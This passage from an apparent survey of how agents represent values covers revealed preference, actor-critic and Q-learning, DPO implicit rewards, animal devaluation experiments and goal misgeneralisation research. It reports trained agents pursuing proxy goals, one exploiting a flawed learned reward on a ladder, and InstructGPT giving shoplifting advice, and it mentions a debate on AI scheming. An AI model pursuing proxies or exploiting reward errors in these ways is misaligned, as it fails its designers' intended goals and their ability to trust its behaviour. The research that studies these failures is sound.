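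They also argue that choices often fit several explanations. In an example from Amartya Sen, a dinner guest who likes large apples takes the medium one when the host offers a large, a medium and a small apple. When the large one is gone, the guest takes the small one. No ranking of the apples alone produces both choices, because the guest chooses medium over small the first time and small over medium the second. The guest may be following a rule never to take the largest, seeking the host's approval, or ranking apples together with the occasion. All three explanations fit, but one of them can still be right, and a frank conversation or a new situation might show which.

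The coffee drinker shows why this matters for prediction. If we watched her only on quiet days, a utility function that always puts coffee above tea would fit everything we saw. Beck points out that this function would summarise her choices adequately but misdescribe the mechanism, which responds to meetings. A behaviourist can answer that her dispositions include what she would do on days we did not observe. *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* makes a related argument against Dietrich and List, that functionalist hypotheses reduce to hypotheses about dispositions to respond to inputs with outputs.

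This objection is strongest when an experimenter can only change the agent's surroundings. With an artificial agent, we can also change its internal states. Suppose we train a second network to copy a Q-learning agent's choice in every state. The two now have identical dispositions. If we overwrite one of the original agent's stored action values, its behaviour changes, but the copy has no such value to overwrite.

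Two older objections to behaviourism concern belief and causation. Beck describes Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi thinking it is avocado cream. Inferring from this choice that Sam likes wasabi would lead to bad predictions, so nobody can infer preferences from choices without knowing something about beliefs. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts a limited mentalism about the options an agent chooses between, but keeps the behavioural interpretation of preference itself. Beck doubts that the two can be separated this way, because we can't decide which believed features belong in the description of an option without knowing which of them motivate the agent.

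The objection about causation is that a pattern of choices cannot cause the choices that make it up. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that an explanation can work by unifying many observations, without citing a cause. This may be enough for an economist who wants to forecast demand, but an engineer who wants to know which part of an agent to change needs a causal explanation.

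### Values that act only through training

In an actor-critic agent, the critic's values shape the policy during training and then go unused. The critic usually acquires them by *temporal-difference learning*, which corrects each estimate by comparing it with the next one, without waiting for the episode to end. After every step the critic moves its estimate by a fraction $\alpha$ of the temporal-difference error $\delta$:

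$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\delta.$$

In the corridor with the coin in cell 4, suppose every estimate starts at 0 and $\alpha$ is 0.1. In the first episode, the agent walks right from cell 2. The step onto the coin has an error of 10, so the value of cell 3 becomes 1. In the second episode, the step from cell 2 into cell 3 has an error of $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$, so the value of cell 2 rises to 0.09, although that step earned no reward. Over many episodes, the estimates approach 10 for cell 3 and 9 for cell 2.

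The actor needs to know how each action compares with what the policy usually achieves from the same state. This difference is the *advantage*:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s).$$

If the critic's values are exact, the temporal-difference error $\delta$ equals the advantage on average. The actor can therefore use $\delta$ where REINFORCE uses the return minus a baseline, and change each of its parameters $\theta$ in proportion to $\delta\,\partial \log \pi(a \mid s)/\partial \theta$.

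Suppose that, during training, someone changes the critic's value for cell 1 from 8.1 to 12. A step left from cell 2 now has an error of $0.9 \times 12 - 9 = 1.8$, and training makes that step more likely until the critic corrects the estimate. The same edit after training has no effect on a frozen policy. The critic helped to cause the policy but does not cause the actions the policy now takes. This is why the CoinRun agent could walk past the place its critic rated highest.

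A *learned reward function*, a network that stands in for a hand-written reward, also influences an agent through training. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, trained such networks on the true rewards that expert policies earned in simple environments. In one grid, a goal block appeared in either the top-left or the bottom-right corner, and an agent earned 1 for covering it. The learned function gave nearly the right output on these episodes, but it did so by giving 1 whenever no goal block was visible after the step. This worked because an agent that reaches the block hides it. When the researchers removed the block, the function still gave a value close to 1.

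Michaud and colleagues then put blocks in both corners. Reaching one still left the other visible, so the learned reward function now gave about 0 for success and slightly negative values elsewhere. Agents trained on it still earned almost the same true return as agents trained on the true reward, because reaching a block remained the most rewarding option. An error in a reward function affects the policy only if it changes which actions earn the most reward. They describe how adding an object that removes every goal block when the agent touches it would cause such a change. The learned function would reward touching the object, and the true return would be zero.

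### Values consulted at the moment of choice

A Q-learning agent keeps using its values after training. It learns them by a rule much like the critic's:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\bigr].$$

An agent that always takes the higher-valued action goes right in cell 2 of the corridor, where the stored values are 7.29 for "left" and 9 for "right". If we raise the value for "left" to 12, the agent goes left on its next step, with no further training.

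Planning agents also use values, though not necessarily values of actions. A planner uses a world model to predict where each course of action would lead, and a learned value function to score the predicted outcomes. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, analyses such agents under the name *model-based actor-critic*. In his account, reward trains the value function, or critic, which then scores plans, including plans unlike anything the agent has tried. The agent's goals therefore depend mainly on the value function. Even a perfect reward function would not guarantee good plans, because the learned values can differ from it in unfamiliar situations. Editing Byrnes's critic changes the agent's next decision, unlike editing the idle critic in the corridor example.

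An agent that consults its values does not necessarily seek what it rates highly. Suppose a sign error makes a Q-learning agent choose the action with the lowest stored value. In the corridor, it walks to the left-hand wall and stays there. Its choices are consistent, and an observer would infer that it prefers the left-hand wall, which is the reverse of its stored ranking. The stored values still cause its choices, as we could show by editing the values and seeing the choices change. To predict behaviour from a valuation, we need to know how the agent uses it.

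### Values implicit in a policy

Some policies can be rewritten as valuations even though no part of the agent stores a value. The best-known case comes from training language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. One common method first fits a reward function $r(x,y)$, which scores an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. It then looks for a policy with a high expected reward that stays close to a reference policy, usually the model before this stage of training:

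$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The KL divergence measures how far the new answer probabilities have moved from the old ones, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The best policy multiplies each reference probability by the exponential of the scaled reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

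$Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Rafailov and colleagues built *direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, on this identity in 2023. The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt. DPO can therefore train the policy directly, using the log-ratio as the reward instead of a separate reward function.

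Suppose the reference model gives answer A with probability 0.8 and answer B with 0.2. The reward is 0 for A and 1 for B, and $\beta$ is 1. The best policy then gives A with probability 0.60 and B with 0.40. The log-ratios are $-0.30$ for A and $0.70$ for B, and adding $\log Z = 0.30$ recovers rewards of 0 and 1. The implicit reward is higher for B, but the model answers A more often because the reference model gave A a much higher probability.

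This algebra works for any policy that gives every option a nonzero probability. An agent that steps right 85% of the time, compared with a reference that steps either way at random, has an implicit reward of 0.53 for "right" and $-1.20$ for "left". These values describe the agent's habit relative to the chosen reference, and would change with a different one. An implicit reward is close to a behaviourist's preference. We cannot edit it and watch the policy respond, because changing the implicit reward means changing the policy.

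### Making the food worthless

A value in a rat's brain is harder to overwrite than one in a table of numbers, so psychologists use *outcome devaluation*. They change how much an animal wants the result of an action, without letting it learn anything new about the action itself, and see whether it still performs the action.

Suppose an agent has learned that pressing a lever brings one food and pulling a chain brings another. It values pressing the lever at 1.0 and pulling the chain at 0.6, so it presses the lever. We then make the lever's food worthless to the agent while it is away from the lever. If the agent is a planner, it stores which food each action brings separately from how much each food is worth. The next time it chooses, it predicts that pressing the lever will bring the worthless food, values pressing at 0, and pulls the chain.

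A learner that stores only the action's value still has 1.0 for the lever. With a step size of 0.1, each press that earns 0 multiplies this value by 0.9. The value is 0.66 after four presses and $0.9^5 = 0.59$ after five, which is below 0.6, so the learner switches after five further presses. An agent with a stored policy also keeps pressing, and if REINFORCE trained it with no baseline, presses that earn 0 do not change the policy.

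| Agent | What it stores | First choice after devaluation | What makes it switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | the food each action brings, and each food's worth | chain | no further experience |
| Learner with stored action values | 1.0 for the lever, 0.6 for the chain | lever | five worthless presses |
| Learner with a stored policy | a strong tendency to press the lever | lever | updates that make pressing less likely |

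Experimenters run the test without delivering any food, so that the animal cannot learn from encountering the spoiled food at the lever. But an unrewarded press lowers a stored action value whether or not anyone has spoiled the food, so a decline in pressing is not enough. Experimenters therefore also need to compare the animal with others that still like the lever's food.

Adams and Dickinson reported an experiment of this kind in 1981. Hungry rats pressed a lever for one type of food and received another type regardless of what they did. For each rat, the researchers then paired one of the foods with injections of lithium chloride, which causes nausea, to create an aversion to it. When the rats could press the lever again, now without receiving any food, those averse to the lever's food pressed less than those averse to the free food. Since both groups had been ill and had learned to dislike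 a food, the difference depended on which food the lever had delivered. The rats' pressing therefore drew on a memory of its outcome and on how much they now valued that outcome.

This does not hold for every well-learned action. Adams found in 1982 that rats trained with 100 rewarded lever presses pressed less after the food was devalued, while rats trained with 500 kept pressing. Continued pressing is harder to interpret than a decrease, because the animal might have forgotten which food the lever delivers, or its aversion might not carry over from the place where it fell ill. Researchers usually check afterwards that the animal still refuses the food.

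In 2005, Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed an explanation for the change with practice. In their model, the brain has two controllers. One searches a tree of predicted consequences, as the planner does, and the other looks up stored action values. Each controller also tracks how uncertain its estimates are, and the more certain one selects the action. Tree search makes better use of limited experience, so it dominates early in training. But its calculations are noisy, and with enough practice the stored values become more reliable. They then take control, and the animal stops responding to devaluation. The model also explains why actions close to the food, which need only a short search, stay sensitive to devaluation for longer. Under this account, whether a rat acts on the present value of the food can change with practice, even for the same lever.

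In each of these devaluation experiments, the animal had to experience the food's new effect before its behaviour changed. Robinson and Berridge removed this step in 2013. Rats learned that the appearance of one lever predicted a squirt of intensely salty water into the mouth, and they began to turn away from the lever. Another lever predicted sugar. The researchers then gave the rats drugs that caused a severe salt deficit, a state the rats had never been in. At the next test, before they had tasted salt in this state, the rats rushed to the salt lever, sniffing and nibbling it much as they did the sugar lever.

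A stored value for the salt lever would still have been strongly negative. A planner's value for salt would also have been negative if it came only from past tastes, which were all unpleasant. The rats must have combined a memory of what the lever predicted with their current bodily state. But the experiment measured attraction to a cue, and the salt arrived whatever the rats did. It shows that wanting can change without new learning, but not that the rats would have worked to get salt.

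### Whether brains store values at all

In Daw, Niv and Dayan's model, both controllers use values. Habits can be explained without them, because a stored policy is as insensitive to devaluation as a stored action value. Bennett, Niv and Langdon argued for such an account in *Value-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2021), proposing policy-gradient learning as a minimal model of how animals learn to act for rewards. Hayden and Niv (2021) went further and argued against the view that the brain represents economic values at all. An animal may learn directly what to do, or compare options feature by feature, without putting them on a common scale. Brain activity that rises with value might then reflect something that usually accompanies value, such as attention or readiness to act.

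The reply to this view rests largely on recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes. Experimenters let monkeys choose between two juices in varying amounts, infer the relative value of the juices from those choices, and look for neurons whose firing varies with these values. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* (2020) reviews the results. Some cells encode the value of one of the juices on offer, others encode which juice the monkey chose, and others encode the value of the chosen juice. Fluctuations in this activity from trial to trial correlate with variation in the monkeys' choices.

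These findings are indirect evidence of valuation, because experimenters infer the values from the monkey's choices. A cell that tracks an inferred value may be tracking how strongly the monkey is disposed to choose that juice. Cells that track one juice's inferred value count against the idea that the brain only compares options, but they do not rule out a policy that assigns each option a strength.

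*Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (2025) describes experiments in which orbitofrontal neurons responded to an odour associated with a juice, and responded less once the animal had drunk its fill of that juice. The signal tracked the outcome's current value, as a planner's valuation should. Electrical stimulation tests causation more directly. According to *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* (2022), stimulation experiments causally link choice to the values that orbitofrontal neurons encode. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa, 2022) concludes that the region takes part in comparing the options.

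Inactivating the orbitofrontal cortex has produced less consistent results. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018) reports its result in the title, and notes that orbitofrontal cells often fail to encode value separately from other information. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023) describes the effects of lesions and inactivation as conflicting. It adds that several other regions also carry value signals, and that interfering with them changes decisions too. If other regions can take over, one region's signal could therefore affect choices in a healthy brain without being necessary for them.

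The value-free accounts are most persuasive for habits, where neither devaluation nor ordinary choice data can distinguish a stored value from a stored policy. They explain less well why the rats of 1981 changed their behaviour before pressing could teach them anything. A tendency to press could not produce that change alone. The rats also needed information about the outcome and some way of responding to its present worth, though this response need not have involved a number on a universal scale.

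### How language models rank answers

The same issue is easier to measure in language models, because researchers can read off the exact probability a model gives to any answer. If preference training gave a model a good internal ranking of answers, we might expect the model to give the preferred answer in each pair a higher probability. Angelica Chen and colleagues tested this in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024). Most leading preference-tuned models of the time did so in fewer than 60% of pairs from common datasets, where guessing would score 50%. The researchers also found that DPO has difficulty correcting even mild ranking errors in the reference model.

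The earlier example with answers A and B shows how this can happen. Training raised B from 0.2 to 0.4, exactly as the reward required, but the model would still count as ranking the pair wrongly. A model can therefore learn from training and still have low ranking accuracy. Its answer probabilities are a poor record of the preferences used in training because they also reflect how likely it found each wording beforehand. Dividing by the reference probability, as the implicit reward does, removes this influence.

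The implicit reward has a weakness of its own. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared it with an *explicit reward model*, which adds a small scoring layer to a language model. The layer takes the network's internal representation of a prompt and answer, $\mathbf{h}_{x,y}$, and computes a weighted sum. The two rewards are

$$r_{\text{explicit}}(x,y) = \langle \mathbf{u}, \mathbf{h}_{x,y} \rangle, \qquad r_{\text{implicit}}(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

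Both kinds of reward model can start from the same language model and train on the same pairs of answers. They can also use the same loss, which falls as the preferred answer's reward rises above the other's. Earlier studies had still found that implicit models usually rank unfamiliar answers less accurately than the other kind.

One suggested reason was that an implicit model must learn a harder task. Raising an answer's implicit reward raises its probability, so the model seems to need to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. But Razin and colleagues prove that the model can score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ without raising the total probability of correct answers by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With a margin of 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference model writes a correct answer once in a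 trillion attempts, the trained model could rank answers perfectly and still write a correct one only about once in 45 million.

They checked this on the puzzle of finding a route through a network of points that visits each point once and returns to the start. Solutions to this puzzle are easy to verify but hard to find. The implicit model told valid routes from invalid ones in 99.3% of test pairs, slightly better than the explicit model's 98.0%, but never produced a valid route when asked for one.

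Razin and colleagues trace the difference in generalisation to how each reward changes during training. If the network's representations stay fixed, an update to the explicit model raises the reward of any new answer whose representation resembles the preferred answer's more than the rejected one's. Because these representations capture much of an answer's meaning, the reward of a paraphrase rises too. The implicit reward depends on particular words. Probabilities for the next word must add up to 1, so making "yes" more likely after a question takes probability from alternatives such as "certainly". Training on one wording can thus lower the implicit reward of a paraphrase.

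In a small experiment, researchers wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, then trained explicit and implicit models to prefer agreement. Both kinds of model were perfect on the original wordings. On paraphrases, the explicit models stayed perfect, while the implicit models were right about 2% of the time. Chance would be about 50%, so training had pushed the paraphrases in the wrong direction. The underlying language models had not necessarily begun to disagree with people, because most of the added probability went to the trained wordings of agreement, which they could still use.

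The researchers then trained both kinds of reward model using six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. One set of runs used general chat data and another used mathematics problems. The tests changed either the subject matter or the wording of familiar material, for instance by paraphrasing or translating it.

| Training data | Test | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
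| General chat | new examples of the same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | changed wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | changed subject | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | new examples of the same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | changed wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | changed subject | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit models did better on new wording in both settings. The implicit models did better when trained on chat and tested on mathematics and code, but neither kind did much better than chance when trained on mathematics and tested on chat and code. Sensitivity to words explains the failures on changed wording well, but it doesn't explain the implicit models' advantage on new subjects. Razin and colleagues leave that question to future work.

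The results are evidence against treating a language model's valuation as a single thing that any convenient measurement will reveal. Two rewards read from nearly the same network, trained on the same preferences, can rank the same pair of answers in opposite orders. Utilities fitted to the model's stated choices are a third measurement. The two rewards also act at different points. In best-of-$n$ sampling, a mistake in an explicit reward model's scores directly changes which answer the user receives. Editing the scoring layer would change the system's next choice without changing the language model that writes the answers.

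## What agents do when training correlations break

Goal misgeneralisation is the competent pursuit of a proxy goal after a distribution shift. Langosco and colleagues studied it by building test environments that separate features that had occurred together in training. Their formal definition requires the agent to be goal-directed, meaning that a goal explains its movements better than a fixed set of responses does. It also requires the agent's reward to be low, but *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the definition does not specify how low.

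Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add that the agent must still be capable of the intended task, in the sense that a little tuning would get it to do the task well. The table compares goal misgeneralisation with a loss of capability and a badly specified reward in CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin:

| Failure | What the agent does when the coin moves | Score on the reward it trained on |
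|---|---|---|
| Loss of capability | gets stuck or dies | low |
| Goal misgeneralisation | runs skilfully to the end of the level and misses the coin | low |
| Badly specified reward, such as points for distance | runs skilfully to the end of the level and misses the coin | high |

Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralisation. First, training must be diverse enough for the agent to learn robust skills, because otherwise it tends to memorise sequences of moves that fail as soon as anything changes. Second, some proxy must correlate with the intended objective in training and stop correlating with it afterwards. Complex tasks easily meet both conditions, but meeting them does not guarantee goal misgeneralisation. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a similar general result, that training in an environment that is ambiguous between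 goals may lead to goal misgeneralisation.

Which goal an agent learns then depends on its *inductive biases*, the tendencies of a network and its training algorithm to find some solutions more readily than others. It may also depend on what the agent learned earlier. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this by training agents on one goal object and then another. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy when it is easier to detect or comes up more often than the intended objective.

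### Coins, cheese and keys

In the CoinRun experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The layouts varied, but the coin always lay at the right end, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random places within reach. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

They also trained new agents with the coin placed at random in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels made the agents much better at pursuing the coin, and larger shares helped further. Varying the layouts had not had this effect because going to the end still earned the full reward in every level. With the coin placed at random, that rule sometimes failed.

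Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network with memory. Their agent also ran to the end of the level. It earned almost the same reward when they made the coin invisible, which suggests that it collected coins mainly by bumping into them. Langosco's agent missed the coin less often than a policy that couldn't see it would have, so the coin had at least some influence on that agent's behavior. In the replication, varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere.

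Another experiment used a maze in which a mouse searches for cheese. After training with the cheese always in the upper right corner, the agent went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training. Agents found the cheese more reliably as this region grew, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though location had become an imperfect guide.

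In another maze, the reward in training was a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so location played no part. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the agent had to choose between matching the colour and matching the shape. It chose the yellow gem 89% of the time (n=102, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem).

In the maze game Keys and Chests, the agent gets a reward for each chest it opens, and opening a chest uses up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting, but the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although the delay reduced its discounted return. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, displayed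 in a corner of the screen. It pursued keys as a goal in themselves, though they were only a means to the reward. One possible reason is that the agent met keys more often than it earned rewards in training, which made "collect keys" easier to learn.

### The critic's wall and the actor's direction

The CoinRun agent used an actor-critic design, so the researchers could also check whether its critic had learned to value the coin. They compared the critic's outputs on 950 images from different stages of the game's levels, with and without a visible coin. The output was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. Maps of the pixels that most affected the output highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin.

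To test the actor, they made the end wall permeable, as they had in the corridor. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it walked through and kept going right. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. The agent was thus rewarded for one thing, while its critic valued another and its policy pursued a third.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the agent in the CoinRun experiment ignored the coin and went to the coin's original location. This summary fits the critic better than the actor, which walked past that location as soon as it could.

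The mismatch probably arose because the actor and the critic need different information. Moving right is nearly always correct in CoinRun, so the actor can do well without information about how close the end is. The critic has to predict discounted reward, and the end wall is an obvious sign that the coin is near.

Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, found a related division between the actor and the critic when each had its own network. They used the same training algorithm as Langosco and colleagues, on the family of games that includes CoinRun. The actor's features carried 20% less information about which training level the agent was in than a shared network's features did, and the critic's carried 35% more. The actor's features also made it easier to identify which action the agent had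 taken, while the critic's made it harder. The actor and critic in Langosco's agent diverged even though they shared most of their network, so a mismatch does not require separate networks.

The result is strong evidence about this agent. Although the critic had helped train the actor, using the critic's values to predict the actor's behaviour at the permeable wall would have failed every time. The result is much weaker evidence about agents in general. A critic forecasts reward, so a high value at the wall is a mistaken forecast and need not resemble a desire for walls. The mismatch also depends on a design that does not use the critic after training; a planner with the same values would have stopped at the wall. The replication by Shah and colleagues supports the finding about the actor's behaviour in a second architecture, but it varied only the coin, so it provides no evidence about the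 critic.

### Followers, monsters and redundant questions

Shah and colleagues looked for the same failure in other kinds of learning system. One agent, from earlier research on imitation, had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed between episodes. In training, an expert partner visited them in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following and was penalised repeatedly, even though it could observe its latest reward. It did far worse than an agent moving at random. When the researchers instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which is a loss of capability.

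A distribution shift can also come from the agent's own success. In one grid world, agents gained reward for collecting apples and lost it when monsters caught them. They could also pick up shields, which earned no reward but destroyed any monster they met. Agents trained on 25-step episodes nearly always had monsters around them, so they learned to concentrate on shields. In 200-step episodes, they often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced a world without monsters, and they switched to apples once the monsters were gone.

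Letting the agent keep learning does not remove the problem. In another grid world, an agent earned rewards for chopping trees, which grew back faster when more of them were left standing. While the agent was still unskilled, getting better at chopping always increased its reward. Once it was skilled, it cut down nearly every tree, and its reward stayed close to zero for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. When the minimum regrowth rate was set to zero, the agent drove the trees extinct and could never recover.

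Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, made a similar mistake without any reinforcement learning. Its prompt contained ten example dialogues in which it asked for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluated an expression. When given an expression with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. It had evidently learned from the examples to ask a question before answering, even when it didn't need to.

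Goal misgeneralisation can be hard to distinguish from a badly specified reward. OpenAI trained the language model InstructGPT to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but the model gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. If the people who rated its answers in training would have preferred a refusal, this was goal misgeneralisation. But OpenAI had told them to put helpfulness first, so they might have rewarded the advice, and Shah and colleagues leave the case undecided. They also note that they designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralisation, so the examples are weak evidence of how common it is.

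### Training against the worst case

Adding a few levels with a misplaced coin works if the designers already suspect that the coin's position matters. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied a way of finding such levels automatically. Ordinary training maximises the average return over a fixed mix of levels. Their alternative minimises the worst-case *regret*, where the regret of a policy $\pi$ on a level $\theta$ is the amount by which its return falls short of the best possible:

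$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

Suppose that finding the cheese gives a return of 1, missing it gives 0, and the cheese is in its usual corner in 99% of training mazes. An agent that always goes to the corner averages 0.99, so training that accepts any policy within 0.02 of the best average can accept this one. If an adversary instead chooses the mazes to maximise the agent's regret, it picks only mazes with the cheese elsewhere, where the agent's regret is 1. The agent can then reduce its regret only by learning to go to the cheese.

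The paper proves a general version of each half of this example. A level is "separating" if an agent that pursues the proxy on it can lose a substantial part of the true return. If the share of separating levels in training is no larger than the shortfall allowed in training, ordinary training can accept a policy that pursues the proxy after the shift and does badly on the true goal. But if a policy's worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum, its average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best on any mix of levels. The minimum is 0, because an agent that can see which level it is in could in principle act optimally on all of them, so such a policy has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every level.

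The result about ordinary training shows only that misgeneralisation is possible, because it leaves out inductive biases. The guarantee for regret-based training covers only levels the adversary can choose, and it assumes the reward is correct on all of them. It gives no protection in situations that designers cannot produce before deployment, or in which they do not know what they would want.

The researchers tested these ideas in three grid-world mazes: one where the cheese usually lay in a corner, one where it usually lay on a dish, and a version of Keys and Chests. They varied the share of separating levels from 0.001% to 10%. Agents given ordinary training misgeneralised in the corner and keys mazes until the share reached about 10%, while in the dish maze about 1% was enough to prevent this. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

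The regret-based methods stored levels on which the agent's estimated regret was high and trained on them more often. With 1% separating levels, all of these methods succeeded in the corner maze. The most advanced version also made small edits to the stored levels and had access to the best possible return on each one. It was robust in all three environments at every nonzero share of separating levels the researchers tried.

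Outside simple mazes, designers rarely know the best possible return. A more practical method estimates it from the highest return the agent has achieved on that level. This worked badly in Keys and Chests, where the level-editing method did worse than ordinary training. Agents there seldom did well by luck on separating levels, so their regret looked smaller than it was. The simpler methods also failed when separating levels were very rare. If such levels never appear and the edits cannot create them, the adversary cannot choose them.

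### When the reward confuses means with ends

The agent in Keys and Chests treated keys as an end even though its reward was correct. A reward function fitted to people's choices can contain this mistake from the start, as the corridor example showed. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* examines how much harm this mistake does in an example with three states. The agent stays in a common state, with a reward of 0, until it manages to move to an intermediate state, with a reward of −1. From there, it can either move to the goal, which gives a large reward and returns it to the common state, or stay and receive −1 on every step.

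Suppose the goal gives a reward of 100 and the wait in the common state averages 98 steps. A full cycle then averages 100 steps and gives a total reward of 99, so the best policy averages 0.99 per step. Staying in the intermediate state averages −1 per step, the worst possible result. But the intermediate state has a high value because the goal is one step away. With the common state's value set at 0, the intermediate state has a value of about 97 and the goal about 99.

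If the fitted reward is 95% true reward and 5% value, the intermediate state gives a reward of about 3.9 and the goal about 100. An agent that stays in the intermediate state gets 3.9 per step, while one that keeps completing the cycle averages about 1.04. Optimising a slightly wrong reward therefore leads to the worst outcome under the true reward. The paper proves that any fixed degree of confusion, however small, has this effect in the example if the goal's reward is large enough and the wait is long enough.

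The paper suggests that the danger is greatest where an agent cannot often revisit states with high reward, but can easily revisit states with high value and little reward. The video game Montezuma's Revenge has both features. To finish a level, the agent must cross a ladder and get a key, and finishing ends the game. In an experiment that Ibarz and colleagues reported in 2018, an agent trained on a learned reward function climbed to the top rung of the ladder and stayed there, because the function gave that position a high reward. The paper's theorem covers only its three-state example, and it warns that learned rewards in practice are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

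The failures of the ladder agent and the key-hoarding agent look alike but need different remedies. The ladder agent scored well on a bad reward, so more varied training on the same reward would not help it. More varied training might help the key-hoarding agent, which scored badly on a good reward.

### Is a wrong goal more than a description?

One objection is that these agents simply learned rules that fitted their training and failed elsewhere, and that "it pursues the wrong goal" is only an observer's way of describing the failure. In a debate about whether AI systems will scheme, the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued against "goal realism", the view that a system's goals exist as something beyond its patterns of behaviour. Shah and colleagues' definition does not resolve the objection, because it counts any task that a system performs well as a goal consistent with its behaviour, and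 requires no internal representation or desire. They even apply it to an image classifier that labelled animals as wolves whenever the picture contained snow, where saying that its goal was to detect snow adds little to the description.

In the maze experiment with the gem, training rewarded reaching a yellow line, and the test mazes did not contain one. The agent's preference for colour over shape is therefore a mistake only if the designers meant it to pursue the shape.

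Descriptions in terms of goals can still be tested. "Go to the wall" and "go right" predicted different behaviour at the permeable wall, and the first prediction failed. Whether a failing agent is competent also matters in practice, since the agent that followed the anti-expert did worse than a random one. But an objector can accept all this and say that the agents had robust dispositions rather than goals, such as moving right while avoiding obstacles. If a policy is simple enough to read, we can state the disposition directly. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a decision-tree policy whose readable rules solved a task with the goal in a fixed corner but did not generalise to the goal itself.

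Looking inside a network provides better evidence than describing its behaviour, because researchers can change what they find there and see whether the agent acts differently. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined one of Langosco's maze agents, trained with the cheese somewhere in a five-by-five region in the upper right corner. Halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels tracked the position of the cheese. Replacing the activity in these channels with activity from another maze changed the agent's most likely action at a key junction in 40% of cases if the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% if it was in the same place. Setting just one of the 32,768 activations at that layer to a high value often sent the agent towards the matching part of the maze.

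The study also found that "go to the corner" was a poor description of this agent. In about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Three measures of distance predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy, and it was more likely to go for nearby cheese. It seems to have had at least two dispositions, and the maze affected which one prevailed. The agent sometimes ignored a location targeted by an edit, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese. Moving the real cheese redirected it more reliably than any edit did, so other parts of the network must also have tracked the cheese.

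The internal evidence therefore supports attributing the intended goal, reaching the cheese, to this agent. Mini and colleagues found channels that represent the cheese but did not identify any that represent the corner. The agent's pursuit of the corner may be only a habit of heading up and to the right.

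## When a policy can be described as maximising one utility function

Whether one utility function can describe a policy depends on what the function may assign numbers to. The maze agent sometimes went for the cheese and sometimes for the corner, so no function that ranks only those two destinations can fit its choices. But the agent tended to go for nearby cheese, so a function that also depended on distance would fit better, and one that depended on every detail of every maze could fit perfectly.

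### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

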